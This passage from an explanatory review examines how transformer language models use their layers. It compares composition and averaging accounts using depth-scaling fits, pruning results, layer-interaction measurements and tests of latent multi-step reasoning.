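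Training also affects how models use their depth. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When they trained all the weights, longer chains took more layers to solve, especially in the larger models. When they trained only LoRA weights in the attention sub-layers, the answers appeared at similar depths for chains of every length. But the LoRA models solved chains longer than any in their training, while the fully trained ones got worse on them, so using more depth wasn't always an advantage.

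Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made comparatively little difference. The transformer design therefore doesn't prevent this kind of computation, although the finding rests on a few examples the researchers inspected by hand.

### How loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish between the three accounts by measuring how much the direction of the residual stream changes from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers each turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers between them turned it by much smaller and fairly even amounts. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early.

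Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Under composition, a deeper model should instead keep the same early steps and add new ones. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which counts against a smooth path.

They then fitted a formula to 203 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which trained many models of different sizes:

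loss = a / width^p + b / depth^q + c / data^r + floor

The depth exponent q was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 if the first and last layers aren't counted. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

The formula fits well, with a typical error of 0.4%, but the exponent is less certain than this suggests. Width and depth usually increase together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, a much narrower margin than the original fit gave, so at least one of the two margins is probably misleading.

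To see which explanations could produce such an exponent, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention. Student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a fixed 128-layer teacher. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its residual stream followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent approached 3 once they were well trained. When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, the path was jagged and the exponent stayed close to 1.

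The fitted exponent for language models is much closer to 1 than to 3, which favours averaging as the explanation. However, students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed near 1 when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked because those students learned so slowly. Averaging is therefore the better explanation only if large language models are closer to fully trained than those students were, or if the language models' jagged paths rule out smooth dynamics.

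### Why averaging gives one over depth

Suppose the stream needs a correction t, and each of L layers makes its own estimate of it. Layer l adds (t + e_l) / L, where e_l is its error. Together the layers add

t + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L) / L

Suppose also that the errors are independent, average zero and have an average squared length of v. The squared length of their sum is then Lv on average, because the products of different errors cancel. Dividing the sum by L divides its squared length by L²:

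average squared error = Lv / L² = v / L

Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, since its slope there is zero. The part of the loss caused by these errors is therefore proportional to 1/L. If the layers shared some of the same error, averaging over any number of layers would not remove the shared error.

Under this rule, the depth term is a third higher for a model trained with 24 layers than for one trained with 32. The total loss rises much less. If the depth term contributes 0.03 nats to a loss of 2.50 at 32 layers, training with 24 raises the term to 0.04 and the total to 2.51. With exponents from 0.9 to 1.5, the range of the first fit, the depth term would rise by 30% to 54%.

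This applies to models trained at each depth. In a 24-layer model, each layer has learned to supply 1/24 of the correction. If we delete eight layers from a 32-layer model, the other 24 still supply 1/32 each, so a quarter of the correction is missing. Taking both the squared length of t and v to be 1, the errors are:

| Model | Missing correction | Averaged errors | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
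| Trained with 32 layers | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Trained with 24 layers | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Cut from 32 layers to 24 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.086 |

Multiplying the remaining contributions by 4/3 would lower the last figure to 0.042, the same as for the model trained with 24 layers. The final normalisation might do some of this rescaling, and recovery training could do more.

Removing layers harms real models far more than this example suggests, because the layers also use one another's output. In the models that Muhtar and colleagues trained, perplexity was less than 1% higher with 24 layers than with 32. When Yun and colleagues removed seven of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, its perplexity more than doubled. The models and texts differ, but the gap is far too large to use the inverse depth law to predict damage from pruning.

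### Layers that depend on one another

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this dependence directly. For two neighbouring layers, they calculated how much the first one changes what the second one adds:

U = f_2(x + f_1(x)) − f_2(x)

This is the same difference, with the sign reversed, that stops the damage from two deletions from adding up.

For three layers, let F_12 be the stream after running only layers 1 and 2, and so on. The part that needs all three is

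U = F_123 − F_12 − F_13 − F_23 + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 − x

The formula subtracts everything that single layers or pairs of layers can produce. The result is non-zero if, for instance, layer 3 writes something only when layers 1 and 2 have both run.

Kim and Lim tracked this quantity through the training of seven models, for groups of two to six neighbouring layers. They divided its length by the length of what the last layer in the group added. This ratio can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the layer's output. It rose for every model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.11 before training to 0.54 afterwards for groups of three, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six.

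In all 35 comparisons, subtracting this joint component from the stream also did more harm than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, subtracting the joint component never raised perplexity more than 2.7-fold.

The results are strong evidence that the layers aren't fully independent, but they don't show that the layers carry out successive steps of reasoning. A layer might depend on an earlier one because it corrects that layer's errors. Calculating U also requires running layers on streams that never occurred in training, so part of the measured interaction may be a response to unfamiliar input. A random vector is also a fairly weak control, since most random directions may have little effect on later layers.

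In Pythia-410M, the interactions became concentrated in a band of layers just after the start. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the first half build on one another more than those in the second. Composition and averaging could therefore describe different parts of the same model.

### Evidence of several steps in one pass

Some mechanisms clearly need more than one layer. An induction head, for example, relies on an attention head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token. The induction head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Csordás and colleagues saw signs of such mechanisms when they removed one layer's contribution from each later layer's input in turn. A few pairs of layers, not all of them adjacent, interacted strongly.

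In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison describes two 2025 Anthropic papers that trace chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features representing Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The model also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers traced these links in a simplified replacement for the model, then checked them by suppressing features in the real one.

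Csordás and colleagues accept that such circuits span several layers. But they know of no evidence that models combine mechanisms more flexibly, using the same mechanism to give an answer directly in some cases and feeding its result into another complex mechanism in others.

Tests of two-step questions give mixed results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned invented facts, so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answers. Without writing intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This shows that they can take two steps in one pass, but not with every fact they have learned.

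*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions that combine real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. The older Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. If each step succeeded independently at the same rate, 60% on two steps would imply about 46% on three. Gemini's actual score could be lower because longer chains run out of usable layers, or because the three-step questions involved harder facts.

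Curth and colleagues also point to theoretical work that treats depth as a bottleneck for algorithmic and reasoning tasks. A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes a token. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can feed a result back in and run all its layers again. These results concern what a transformer can do in principle, and a trained model may fall well short of it.

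Removing a single middle layer can make a model fail simple sums on the first token. This wouldn't happen if the other layers all made equally good versions of the same correction, so the removed layer does something the rest can't replace. The failure doesn't show whether that layer computes an intermediate result or only passes one on.

### Rare steps behind a small average

Composition and averaging are easier to reconcile if layers work in groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that each group could have its own function, with averaging inside the group and composition between groups. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". After corrupting the landmark's name, they restored the original stream at one token and layer at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle". Restoring the stream in either of two separate groups of layers could recover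 the answer. The earlier group seemed to retrieve facts about the landmark, and the later one seemed to select the city.

In a model built like this, adding layers would mostly make the groups larger, and the average loss would follow the inverse depth law. Deleting one layer from a large group would do little damage, but deleting the whole group would remove a necessary step. A step that only one or two layers can perform would be easy to remove, and the average loss would barely rise if few tokens needed it.

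If such a step lowered the loss by 3 nats on one token in 500, it would lower the average loss by only 0.006 nats. The fitted scaling formula is typically off by 0.4%, or 0.01 nats on a model with a loss of 2.5, so it could fit just as well whether or not the step existed.

The same arithmetic can apply to deletion. Removing layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B more than halved its GSM8K accuracy but raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.047 nats per token. The same average rise over a 200-token solution would total about 9 nats. This would barely affect any single token if it were spread evenly, but if it all fell on three crucial numbers, the probability of each would drop to about 4% of its original value.

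The tests by Csordás and colleagues should be better at finding rare steps, because they record the largest effect instead of the average. Csordás and colleagues found little sign that late layers compute results that later tokens use, which suggests that any such steps happen mostly in the first half of the layers. But their main tests covered only ten grade-school problems. Measuring the loss on each token in a large set of worked solutions, with and without each layer, would show whether removing a layer raises the loss mainly on the numbers the model has to compute.
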